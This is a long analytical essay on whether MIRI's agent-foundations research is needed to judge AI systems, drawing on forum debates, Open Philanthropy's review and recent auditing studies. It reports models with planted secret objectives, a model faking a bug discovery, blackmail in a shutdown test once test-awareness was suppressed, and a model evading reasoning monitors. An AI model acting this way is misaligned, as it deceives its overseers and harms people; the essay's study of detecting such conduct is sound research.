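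The program doesn't need to apply Bayes's rule, and it runs the same way whether or not the designer knows the derivation. But knowing the derivation helps the designer judge the program, because they understand what the penalty assumes and when to change it.

Soares used the same idea to explain why AIXI had so little influence on practice. AIXI combined insights the field was already using, such as complexity penalties and tree search, so it added little for people who knew those parts. He preferred the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of useful basic theory. He said he couldn't tell whether he and Dewey had misunderstood each other about what counts as a basic insight or disagreed about how useful principled justifications are to engineers.

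### Where MIRI's own statements pull apart

Soares had already drawn a similar distinction when he told Taylor that understanding good reasoning would help designers put it in "transparent boxes", but that people could build highly capable systems without that understanding. He added that he would be noticeably less worried if they did need it, because nobody could then reach dangerous capabilities without understanding how the system reasons.

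As Taylor described it, the main purpose of HRAD is for AI development to build from the ground up on a core of good reasoning. This purpose depends on what the rest of the field does.

Taylor and Soares described different purposes. If someone reaches AGI first by training an opaque network, the purpose Taylor described has failed, because AI did not develop through the core, but the understanding Soares described could still help people examine the network. Soares's version also goes beyond judging designs, since putting the reasoning in transparent boxes is a decision about how to build the machine.

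In *Comment on decision theory*, first written on social media in 2017 and posted in 2018, Bensinger wrote that MIRI was studying decision theory because it contained a cluster of confusing issues that showed gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not because MIRI wanted to make AGI systems "decision-theoretic". He granted that engineers might build a probabilistic reasoner by trial and error without knowing probability theory, as evolution had done with humans. But they would be "flying blind", unable to say in advance which kinds of design were promising or to find the root causes of problems that came up.

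Bensinger also compared the work to the study of gravitation. Designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering the inverse square law, but knowing the law makes the job much easier. Likewise, he didn't expect implementing an AGI design to look like decision theory.

Yet the same text quotes a passage from Soares that leans towards implementation. Soares described the whole AI problem as taking a function f and finding an input that makes its output large. The input is the AI's next action, encoded as a number, and the output is how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. He wrote that people need a theory of logical uncertainty "so that we can do function optimization", and a decision theory to pick the right version of f.

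The version of f matters. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, a perfect optimiser will defect if f holds the copy's move fixed, and cooperate if f lets that move change with the optimiser's own. A designer might use this only to understand how a trained system weighs its options. But Soares's wording describes what the machine has to do, and a reader could easily conclude that MIRI meant to write the right f into it.

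Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI's later and fuller presentation of the research programme, is closer to Bensinger's position. It separates the complicated engineering problem of building a learning agent that is part of its environment from the problem of working out what it means to build one and, broadly, how such an agent works. The research it describes addresses the second problem.

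In a comment on Bensinger's post, gsastry still took the claim to be that decision theory is a general tool for understanding AI systems and anticipating their behaviour, which sounds more like a claim about prediction. gsastry also suggested that MIRI might think of an idealised reasoner as something like a Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine whose efficiency no real engine can exceed.

The comparison with heat engines works well for judging designs. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can convert at most 1 − 300/600, or half, of that heat into work. If an inventor claims 60 per cent, an engineer can reject the claim without inspecting the engine, even though nobody has built a Carnot engine. If the inventor claims 40 per cent, the limit does not rule out the claim, but it does not show that the engine works either.

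*Modeling versus Implementation*, a May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar imbalance. The post contrasts two uses of theory: drawing safety conclusions from an abstract model of very intelligent agents, and developing a theory until programmers can turn it into code. Its author was fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why an alignment plan would fail. Concluding that a plan will succeed is harder, because the model has to stay accurate through vast increases in intelligence.

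A commenter replied that the two uses lie at opposite ends of a spectrum, and described four points along it:

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm the AI runs, perhaps even about its code.
2. They prove or conjecture theorems about an algorithm that is feasible but uncompetitive, and have good arguments that the real code is close enough to share its safety.
3. The real algorithm takes its inspiration from the ideal one but relies heavily on heuristics.
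4. The ideal, like AIXI, bears little direct resemblance to the real system, but there is still some reason to expect similar properties.

The commenter's example of the third point was deep Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimated long-run scores for every action in every situation, and under suitable conditions the estimates provably converge on the right values. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and loses that general guarantee. Anyone who judges the network by what they know of the table therefore also needs to show that the replacement did not matter. The commenter thought safety required getting as close to the first point as possible, while the post's author thought it unrealistic to do better than the third or fourth.

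The post also repeats the old reading of MIRI as an organisation that intended to build "principled glass-box agents" based on Bayesian decision theory. Manheim, Rice's co-author, objected in the comments that this was "not just misleading, but wrong". He compared a reliable agent design to a rocket that a high-school physics student hopes to build one day, knowing enough to see how much more there is to learn first. He said MIRI's researchers did not know whether Bayesian decision theory or glass-box agents would work, and deconfusion was meant to show them what they were missing.

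Manheim's account explains how both kinds of statement could be sincere, since people can want to understand reasoning first and build on that understanding later. But he goes too far in calling the other reading simply wrong, because Taylor described development through the core as the main purpose of HRAD, and she discussed her post's subject with Soares before writing it.

### A lock for two processes

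Temporal logic is the best example of a theory that helps engineers without being built into their systems. Programmers use it to reason about software in which several processes handle the same data. In a comment under Dewey's assessment, a writer whom Dewey addressed as Kaj compared HRAD to temporal logic.

Suppose two processes, A and B, each have to add 10 to a shared balance of 100. Each one reads the balance, adds 10 and writes the result back. If both read the balance before either writes, both write 110, and 10 has disappeared. Programmers therefore want a lock that lets only one process use the balance at a time. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so they can state exactly what the lock should do:

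- Always, A and B are not both using the balance.
- Always, if a process is waiting for the balance, it will eventually get to use it.

In a simple design, each process raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, uses the balance, and lowers its own flag. The first property holds because, if both processes try to use the balance, whichever raised its flag later will detect the other's raised flag and wait. But if both raise their flags before either checks the other's, each waits forever and the second property fails. Ordinary testing could easily miss this failure, since it happens only when the two flags go up at almost the same moment.

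Gary Peterson published a better design in 1981, which adds a shared note of whose turn it is. After raising its flag, a process gives the turn to the other. It then waits only while the other's flag is up and it is the other's turn. The two can't both be stuck, because the turn belongs to only one of them. If B finishes and immediately raises its flag again, it gives the turn to A, so A goes next. Both properties hold as long as each process keeps running and eventually finishes with the balance.

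The finished program contains no temporal logic. The programmer used the logic to reject one design and accept another. The logic covers only part of the program and, as Kaj pointed out, does not address the user interface or how efficiently the program uses memory and processor time. Kaj guessed that mature HRAD work would similarly provide a set of formal requirements and a model that applies to part of an AI's design, without a complete axiomatic description of the whole. Another commenter said that HRAD is more about defining problems than solving them, and so does not really compete with learning to reason from humans.

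The proof of Peterson's lock is sound, but it assumes that the machine reads and writes memory in the stated order. Many modern processors reorder these operations to save time, and on them the lock can fail unless the programmer adds instructions to prevent the reordering. Checking whether a learned system implements a theory is much harder. A programmer can read the lock's code, but researchers studying a neural network would first have to find the part that does the corresponding job. They would also need to know which properties to check, and researchers have not agreed on a list of properties for good reasoning.

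### Being safe and knowing it

Suppose two programmers have each written a lock, one using the flawed design and the other Peterson's, and both programs have run for a month without trouble. Neither programmer knows any temporal logic. Only the program that uses Peterson's design is correct, but neither programmer has good grounds for saying so.

The commenter who described HRAD as defining problems applied this distinction to AI, writing that fundamental insights might be crucial for reaching high confidence in a supposedly safe AI, but perhaps not for developing one that is in fact safe. Ordinary training might produce a safe system without a theory, but builders might still need a theory to know that the system was safe.

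MIRI's argument, as reconstructed here, is about whether developers can know that a system is safe, so its first conclusion would hold even if most trained systems turned out to be safe. If ten systems behave equally well in tests and eight are safe, developers who cannot tell them apart and pick one at random have an 80 per cent chance of choosing a safe one. That is a poor basis for going ahead if a mistake would be irreversible, and the developers may not know that the figure is 80 per cent. If they are cautious, they might instead discard a system that would have served them well.

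How serious this is depends on how much confidence developers should require. Another commenter suggested that HRAD might let people look inside a machine and predict with extremely high certainty what it will do. Dewey replied that every approach he knew of, including HRAD, would fall well short of proof. He thought the goal in every case was a mixture of a basic explanation of why a system designed in a certain way should be aligned or open to correction, and enough theoretical and empirical understanding to believe that the actual system reliably follows that explanation. He expected successful HRAD work to lend itself better to formal arguments for part of this, but he did not think its certainty would differ in kind from that of the alternatives.

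## Whether a learned system's thinking can be judged without such a theory

How plausible the argument's first conclusion is depends on what developers want to trust a system to do. Take a learned system that forecasts floods for a town. People might call its thinking trustworthy in three senses:

- It is accurate. When it puts the chance of a flood at 30 per cent, a flood follows about 30 per cent of the time.
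- It stays accurate in new conditions. The forecasts remain good after engineers build a dam upstream, even though no river in the training data had one.
- It serves the intended aim. The system reports its best estimate so that people can prepare, and does not shade the figure downwards so that residents complain less about false alarms.

Developers can check a forecaster's ordinary accuracy without a theory of reasoning, by comparing its past forecasts with the floods that occurred. This is harder for very rare floods, because the record may contain only one or two. The first conclusion therefore depends mainly on how the system performs in new conditions and on what its aims are, since a good record is weaker evidence about both. A forecaster can be right for ten years and fail once the dam opens, and one that models the river perfectly can still slant its reports.

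### Two predictors of primes

Soares commented under *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that he thought developers who broadly understand how a system reasons about the world, including how it handles logical uncertainty, are better able to ensure that what it optimises matches its operators' objectives. He expected this to be particularly hard to improvise late in a project.

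He gave no worked case, so the following one is invented. Whether a large number is prime is a matter of logical uncertainty for any reasoner that hasn't done the calculation. Suppose developers have trained two systems to look at a random odd number and estimate the chance that it is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Large even numbers are never prime, so the share among odd numbers is twice as high:

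chance that a random odd number near N is prime ≈ 2 / ln N

Near 10^10, ln N is about 23, and the chance is about 8.7 per cent. Near 10^100, ln N is ten times as large, so the chance is about 0.87 per cent.

Both systems learned from numbers up to 10^10, and within that range both correctly estimate the chance that a random odd number of a given size is prime. For larger numbers, the first system's estimates keep falling, as they should, while the second system's stay at 8.7 per cent. Out of a thousand random odd numbers near 10^100, about 9 will be prime, but the second system's estimate implies 87. Developers can't discover this difference by testing the systems on numbers up to 10^10, however many tests they run, because both systems give the same answers there.

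A developer who knows the formula would know to try much longer numbers, because the right answer depends on the size of the number. An ordinary computer can quickly check whether a hundred-digit number is prime, so the fault would be obvious within minutes.

She could also check how the estimates change after partial work. A third of odd numbers are multiples of 3, and no large multiple of 3 is prime. Ruling out 3 as a divisor should therefore multiply the chance that an odd number is prime by 3/2, which near 10^10 raises it from 8.7 to 13 per cent. Ruling out 5 as well should multiply it by 5/4, to about 16 per cent. If a system has found that a number isn't divisible by 3 and its estimate stays at 8.7 per cent, the estimate doesn't reflect that result. This check is closer to what a theory of logical uncertainty would describe in general, which is how confidence should change while a reasoner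 is still computing.

But number theory supplied the formula and the multipliers, and nobody needs a general account of reasoning to apply them. People did not even need a proof of the formula. Carl Friedrich Gauss guessed how quickly primes become rarer as numbers grow by studying tables in the early 1790s, and nobody proved his guess until 1896. A tester who had never heard of the theorem might also try hundred-digit numbers because the system would have to handle them in use.

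A general theory would be more useful where no specialist has a formula and nobody can quickly check the answer, such as when a system estimates how likely a ten-year plan is to work. The theory would not supply the right probability, but it could help people criticise how the system reached its estimate, for example if its confidence rose for no reason as it kept thinking.

Whether a general account of reasoning would help is an empirical question. One commenter under Dewey's assessment complained that HRAD had no empirical feedback, and a reply suggested testing whether HRAD helps researchers understand how programs like AlphaGo might fail. If such an account exposed a fault that Go experts and ordinary tests had missed, that would support the first conclusion much better than the primes do.

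Researchers have found a real fault of the same type without any such account. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe an error that Google's language model Gemma-3-27B made when asked to explain a program. The program contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. Called with 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, which doesn't change what the function does, Gemma got the range wrong only once in 30 attempts. It had relied on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic.

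The researchers found this with an automated method. They ran a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second language model picked out unexpected behaviour. An investigating program then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. A full investigation cost a dollar or two. The code itself determined whether Gemma's answer was right, and the method assumed only that a good explanation of a behaviour should help people predict when it will change. This is a cheap way to find where a system stops being accurate, as long as the researchers can create the new conditions and recognise a wrong answer.

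### A sound reasoner with the wrong aim

Even if the theory existed, a system could pass every check it suggested and still have a bad aim. Its good reasoning would then make it more dangerous. Jessica Taylor conceded in her second post that even good top-level reasoning still has to be directed at the right objective.

The first conclusion is therefore too narrow. Developers who had the theory might be able to say that a system thinks well and still not know whether to trust it.

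A defender of MIRI could answer that a standard of accuracy helps developers discover a system's aims. Suppose the upstream gauges support a 30 per cent chance of a flood and the system announces 10 per cent. It may have misread the gauges, or it may have calculated 30 per cent and reported less. Developers can't tell which from a single case. But if the system is excellent at everything else and its errors are always in the direction that avoids complaints, they have reason to suspect its aim. They could not notice this pattern without some idea of what a sound forecaster would have concluded from the same gauges.

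But that idea can come from a hydrologist, just as the formula for primes came from number theory. The method also finds only aims that already affect the system's answers. If a system reported honestly until the town came to depend on it, the hydrologist would notice nothing wrong before then.

### Catching a bad system and clearing a good one

Trials can reveal that a system misbehaves, but passing them doesn't prove that it never will. If a system misbehaves with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, then, developers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. But a system that acts a million times a day could still misbehave nearly a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system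 will face.

Soares was relatively optimistic about catching bad systems. He thought a careful team would probably find misalignment easier to notice than to fix, and he expected that a really serious design flaw would most often just stop the system from working. If he was right, MIRI's theory is less important for detecting problems than for fixing them and knowing when the fix has worked.

Some other commenters doubted that misalignment would be so easy to see. One pointed out that an AI that still needs people's cooperation has a reason to behave well, whatever it wants, until it can do without them. Another replied that waiting is risky for an AI with many rivals, since one of them may get ahead first, so some misaligned systems would act early despite poor odds and reveal themselves. A third answered that an AI with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning later would still wait if it valued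 winning a hundred billion times as much as what it could take now.

Decision theory deals with arguments of this type, and its ordinary version was enough to state all three positions here. The commenters lacked evidence about what goals real systems have and how far ahead they plan. By 2026 researchers had begun to collect some, mostly by building systems with known faults and asking other researchers to find them.

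### Audits of models with planted faults

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a language model to have a secret objective. They taught it that the automated scorers used in its training had biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to satisfy those biases without admitting it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them identified the objective.

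*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this exercise into a larger, repeatable test. The researchers started with one of Meta's Llama models and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising everything that Anthropic's researchers do while treating other people normally. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, they had 56 models. The investigator, an AI called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

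The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only talk to the model. The most useful tool, which had another AI write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models but, on average, slightly reduced success on those trained more thoroughly not to confess. For the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate across all the tools was about 22 per cent.

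None of this required anyone to define sound reasoning. The investigator needed some idea of what bad behaviour looks like, and the researchers could check its guesses because they had planted the answers. So people can sometimes catch a bad system without a theory of good reasoning.

However, the benchmark tests only whether investigators can detect faulty models. All 56 models had something wrong with them, so an investigator who called every model faulty without looking would always be right. A small experiment that included harmless models suggests that recognizing them is hard. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Jordan Taylor (UK AI Security Institute), Black and colleagues (2025) found that investigators could not reliably tell harmless models from ones trained to hide their abilities, and at first suspected all the harmless ones.

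Soares says engineers need concepts to interpret what they find inside a system, and one failure that Sheshadri and colleagues describe fits this claim. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. One tool detected internal activity connected with the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never looked for this form of cheating. The hypothesis it needed was about how programmers cheat, though, and a theory of inference would not obviously have suggested it.

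These success rates probably understate what a better investigator could do, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model and stronger ones were available by late 2026. However, the researchers warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually over a model's whole training.

### Reading a model's internal activity

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a new way of reading such traces, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer updates a long list of numbers. Call the list at layer ℓ h_ℓ and the list at the last layer h_final. The researchers calculated

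J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The derivative measures how much a small change in each number at layer ℓ would change each number at the last layer, for the same token and for later ones. Averaging it over a thousand varied prompts captures what a pattern of activity generally makes the model likely to output and leaves out most of what is peculiar to one passage. To read a layer, the researchers multiply h_ℓ by J_ℓ and apply the model's final step, which turns numbers into scores for words. This produces a ranked list of words the model is in some sense ready to use, including many it never outputs.

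They tried this on the 2025 model with the secret objective. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared near the top of the list as the model began its replies, even when the question was a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. In another case, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" and "fake" appeared in the readings before it had written anything that sounded deceptive.

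The researchers did rely on a theory. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with the model of the brain that inspired much of the work. According to this model, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many separate processes in the brain can use. The model explains which information a mind can report and reason with, but not whether the mind reasons well. So theory helped people look inside a learned system, as Soares had hoped, but it was not the theory MIRI was trying to develop. The readings are also alarming only because people already know what words like "fake" and "bias" mean.

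Finding no alarming words would be much less informative. The researchers do not claim that all misaligned thinking passes through the part of the model they can read, and they suspect that a well-practised bad habit might not. The method also misses many concepts that the model has no single token for.

Even a correct reading may not let people predict what a model will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with three older tools for reading internal activity, but not the July method. They gave an AI predictor a record of something a model had done and a claim about what would change it, such as that renaming max and min would change Gemma's answer. They counted the claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Some predictors saw only the record, while others could also consult one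 of the tools up to five times.

None of the tools improved the predictions, although tools of the same kinds had helped investigators find planted behaviours. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never whether one caused the other. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

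This supports Soares's distinction between transparency and understanding. It is less helpful to the idea that understanding must come from a theory of good reasoning. Such a theory would imply that the names max and min should make no difference to what a function returns. Whether they do make a difference to Gemma is a fact about Gemma, and the researchers established it by changing the names. (They did not allow the tools to alter anything, because a predictor that could do so would almost be running the experiment itself. The test therefore says little about methods that work by intervening in a model.)

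### Systems that recognise a test

The July researchers did intervene in one experiment, and the result makes good behaviour in tests look less reassuring. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 went through six versions 30 times each and never attempted blackmail, but in 71 per cent of the 180 runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

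The researchers then repeated the runs while removing the internal activity associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (about 7 per cent).

By the 3/n rule, 180 clean runs would suggest a true rate below about 1.7 per cent, though the runs are not fully independent because they share six prompts. That estimate may well be right for a model that suspects a test, but it reveals little about one that doesn't. More runs of the original scenario would have made the estimate more precise without fixing this problem. The altered runs are also imperfect evidence. Deleting a concept like "fake" may disturb thinking unrelated to tests, and in the large majority of altered runs the model still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The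 researchers concluded only that awareness of the test was one cause of the good behaviour.

This experiment applies the standard that a trustworthy system should act the same way whether or not it thinks people are testing it. A theory of good reasoning would not supply that standard of conduct. If anything, good reasoning makes the standard harder to meet, because a sound reasoner pays attention to evidence about its situation. When an executive has a convenient secret and a shutdown is planned for the same afternoon, that is good evidence that the scenario is staged. As systems become more accurate, they should get better at recognising tests, which makes it harder to learn their aims by testing them. Premise 3 therefore becomes more plausible as reasoning improves.

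### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other AI systems to search this text for signs of misconduct. When the text is informative, this is an easy way to judge a system, because a reader who has never studied logical uncertainty can usually recognise a plan to cheat.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tests this by measuring how much incriminating information a model's written reasoning contains when the model misbehaves, according to Astra's technical report, or system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Only some of the tests deliberately encourage the model to avoid detection. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes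 the report's finding that monitorability was significantly lower for most output lengths.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra evaded the monitors in some tests where OpenAI instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence of the model hiding messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also stressed that these results came largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misconduct.

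It is unclear how reassuring that last figure is, because fewer warnings could mean that the model behaves better or that its misbehaviour leaves fewer signs for a monitor to find. A company can tell which if its monitors rely mostly on the model's actions, since an unauthorised action is visible in the record whatever reasoning the model wrote. The July attack on Hugging Face was discovered through the agents' actions. But developers value written reasoning partly because it can reveal a bad intention before any bad action.

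The problem was partly expected. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, in which a model passes its internal activity through the same layers several times and so can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reported that the design had alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would copy it and extend it until people could not read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation,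 warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

This kind of monitoring assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour, which is not always true. When Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to models that write out their reasoning, they found that the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even from the written text, and that the text was sometimes misleading about the cause.

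A better understanding of sound inference might help here, in a limited way. Suppose a model reliably solves problems that take a competent person twenty steps, but writes down only three, which are not enough to reach the answer. A reader who knows what the answer requires can tell that the model did the rest of the reasoning without writing it down. A mathematician could do this for a mathematical problem. People have a much vaguer idea of how much reasoning a business plan or a piece of political advice needs, and a general theory could make that idea more exact. The reader would still have to examine the model in some other way to find out whether the missing reasoning was harmless.

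## Whether rival alignment proposals can be judged without such a theory

Soares wrote under *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* that researchers often need basic theory for "evaluating whether you're making progress toward a solution". This is a mild form of the argument's second conclusion, that developers without a theory of good reasoning cannot tell which alignment proposals to believe. He thought AI was a problem with a basic theory because Thomas Bayes's ideas about probability and Judea Pearl's ideas about causation had already turned out to apply to it.

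A proposal can be harder to judge than a system because there may be nothing to run. Suppose a proposal requires people to approve every plan an AI makes before the AI acts on it. Researchers can try this on a system that schedules deliveries, where the approvers can see everything that matters in a plan. If the trial goes well, the researchers still don't know what would happen with a system that plans a whole new industry, because the approvers might be approving steps they don't understand. Testing the proposal on that system would settle the question, but the test itself could do the damage that approval is meant to prevent.

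Funders have to judge such proposals anyway, and in 2016 one of them documented its attempt in detail.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months and received five, all on HRAD. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about systems that reason about computations like their own. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed four of the five. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed the other, an early version of logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

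Christiano was also one of four technical advisers, along with Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Each of the other papers was reviewed by two of the four. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

In an email that Soares later published, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy said he planned to ask the outside reviewers whether each result was new, well argued and hard to get, and whether it improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. He would ask the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and how much the risk from AI would fall with more work like this.

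Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second judgement particularly tentative. Reviewers thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after rejecting a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

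The reviews of one paper show what the disagreement was about. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote software for reasoning in a formal logic about a program that checks proofs about other proof-checking programs, nested to any chosen depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called this the first demonstration of its kind they knew of, and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that the paper did not apply the method to any real self-updating software.

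One of the advisers also found the paper impressive, more so than any other MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than typical safety research. This adviser expected future AI to rely on heuristics, using logic where it helped, and doubted that such systems would run into the problem the paper addressed. Another adviser rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, reasoning that most such research is speculative and is useful only under particular assumptions about how people will build AI.

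So the reviewers could recognise good technical work, but they doubted its relevance, which depended on a forecast of what advanced AI would be like. A theory of good reasoning would not have supplied that forecast, because it describes how a system ought to reason, not how engineers will build one.

### What the reviewers could check

Some of the reviewers' complaints had definite answers. One outside reviewer found gaps in a central proof of a paper on learning from delayed feedback, and wrote that the result could not be considered established, though the proof could probably be repaired. Soares conceded in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper had not used a standard forecasting method, which averages the predictions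 of several experts and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares pointed to an example in the paper where this method fails, which readers can check by working through it. Whenever a fair coin in the example comes up heads, the method ends the run giving heads a probability close to 1, an error that a better forecaster would avoid.

An adviser gave a different example of good research in this area. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run score of each action, tends to overestimate because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate will be +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it will average 0.5. A later method, double Q-learning, picks the action using one set of estimates and scores it using a second, independent set, which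 makes the average error zero in this example. When researchers applied this fix to deep learning systems, performance improved.

Here the proposal had a measurable target, and people could judge it by running it. They needed some probability theory to see why it worked, but not a general theory of good reasoning. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort. But he thought machine learning researchers were already well placed to do this work, and he wanted MIRI to work on problems those researchers would probably neglect.

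Those problems were much harder to score. Soares thought neither of the two main papers on logical uncertainty was very compelling on its own. One showed how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting their logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of π becomes as confident that a distant digit is 5 as that it is 3. Surprisingly, the simplest methods for these two tasks conflicted. MIRI developed logical induction while trying to combine their advantages, and Soares considered it much more interesting than either paper. MIRI (2016) suggested that the reviewers may have missed the importance of the earlier results because it was inherently difficult to assess from the papers alone.

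Yudkowsky expected a deeper problem with judging such work by how impressive it looks. In comments he wrote before the review, he predicted that techniques people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. He also counted Stuart Armstrong's original idea for making an AI indifferent to its off switch as progress. It had "completely failed to work", but anyone who knew about it would at least see that there was an open problem.

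Good conceptual work may look like this from outside, but so can bad conceptual work. A simple idea might or might not be the core of a solution. If reviewers can't judge the work by its difficulty, practical results or finished solutions, they have to rely heavily on the judgement of the people who did it.

Theory did help assess a proposal on one point. An adviser thought that a reasoner working with probabilities would probably escape the logical obstacles to self-trust that a system relying on proof faces. Soares largely agreed, since people manage to trust their own reasoning most of the time, but he wanted to formalize the intuition, and said MIRI had recently had some success with this in its work on logical induction. He also argued against dismissing the problem just because real systems use heuristics, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work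 very well either. Designers can therefore use a theory to learn that an ideal is not worth approximating, but they can't use it to judge a heuristic that approximates no known ideal.

### How much the reviews proved

MIRI had predicted that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not its progress was substantial. If that was right, the reviews were poor evidence. Suppose a funder starts by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the work is valuable. If reviewers are just as likely to be unimpressed by valuable work as by worthless work, their reaction should leave the figure at 30 per cent. But if valuable work leaves them unimpressed half the time and worthless work does so nine times out of ten, the figure should fall:

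0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19 per cent

Dewey thought the reviews were evidence of the second kind. He expected a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognise good basic science of AI, even in an unfamiliar style, and to find HRAD much more interesting if it applied to systems like those they were building. He accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing explained some of the lack of interest. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately and in detail, and had sometimes praised them, which he would not have expected if poor communication were the main problem. Other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as getting AI systems to accept correction, had attracted academic researchers.

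His strongest argument against his own view came from philosophy. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance, mostly because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it had told him so, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for this. He did not explain AI researchers' lack of support for HRAD in the same way, because he knew of no comparable group of them who had studied it closely and been convinced. Given this lack of advocates and his doubts about whether HRAD would apply to early advanced systems, he put the chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help at about 20 per cent if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to a final figure of 10 per cent after comparing HRAD with the alternatives.

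Soares's forecasts also count against the idea that outsiders could not appreciate the work. He had given the proof-checking paper only a 10 per cent chance of a "good" external review, because it left out the connection to AI and he expected that most readers wouldn't understand it. But it was the only paper its outside reviewer clearly admired. The reviewer judged it by the standards of an established field, computer-assisted proof, which the other papers didn't fit as neatly.

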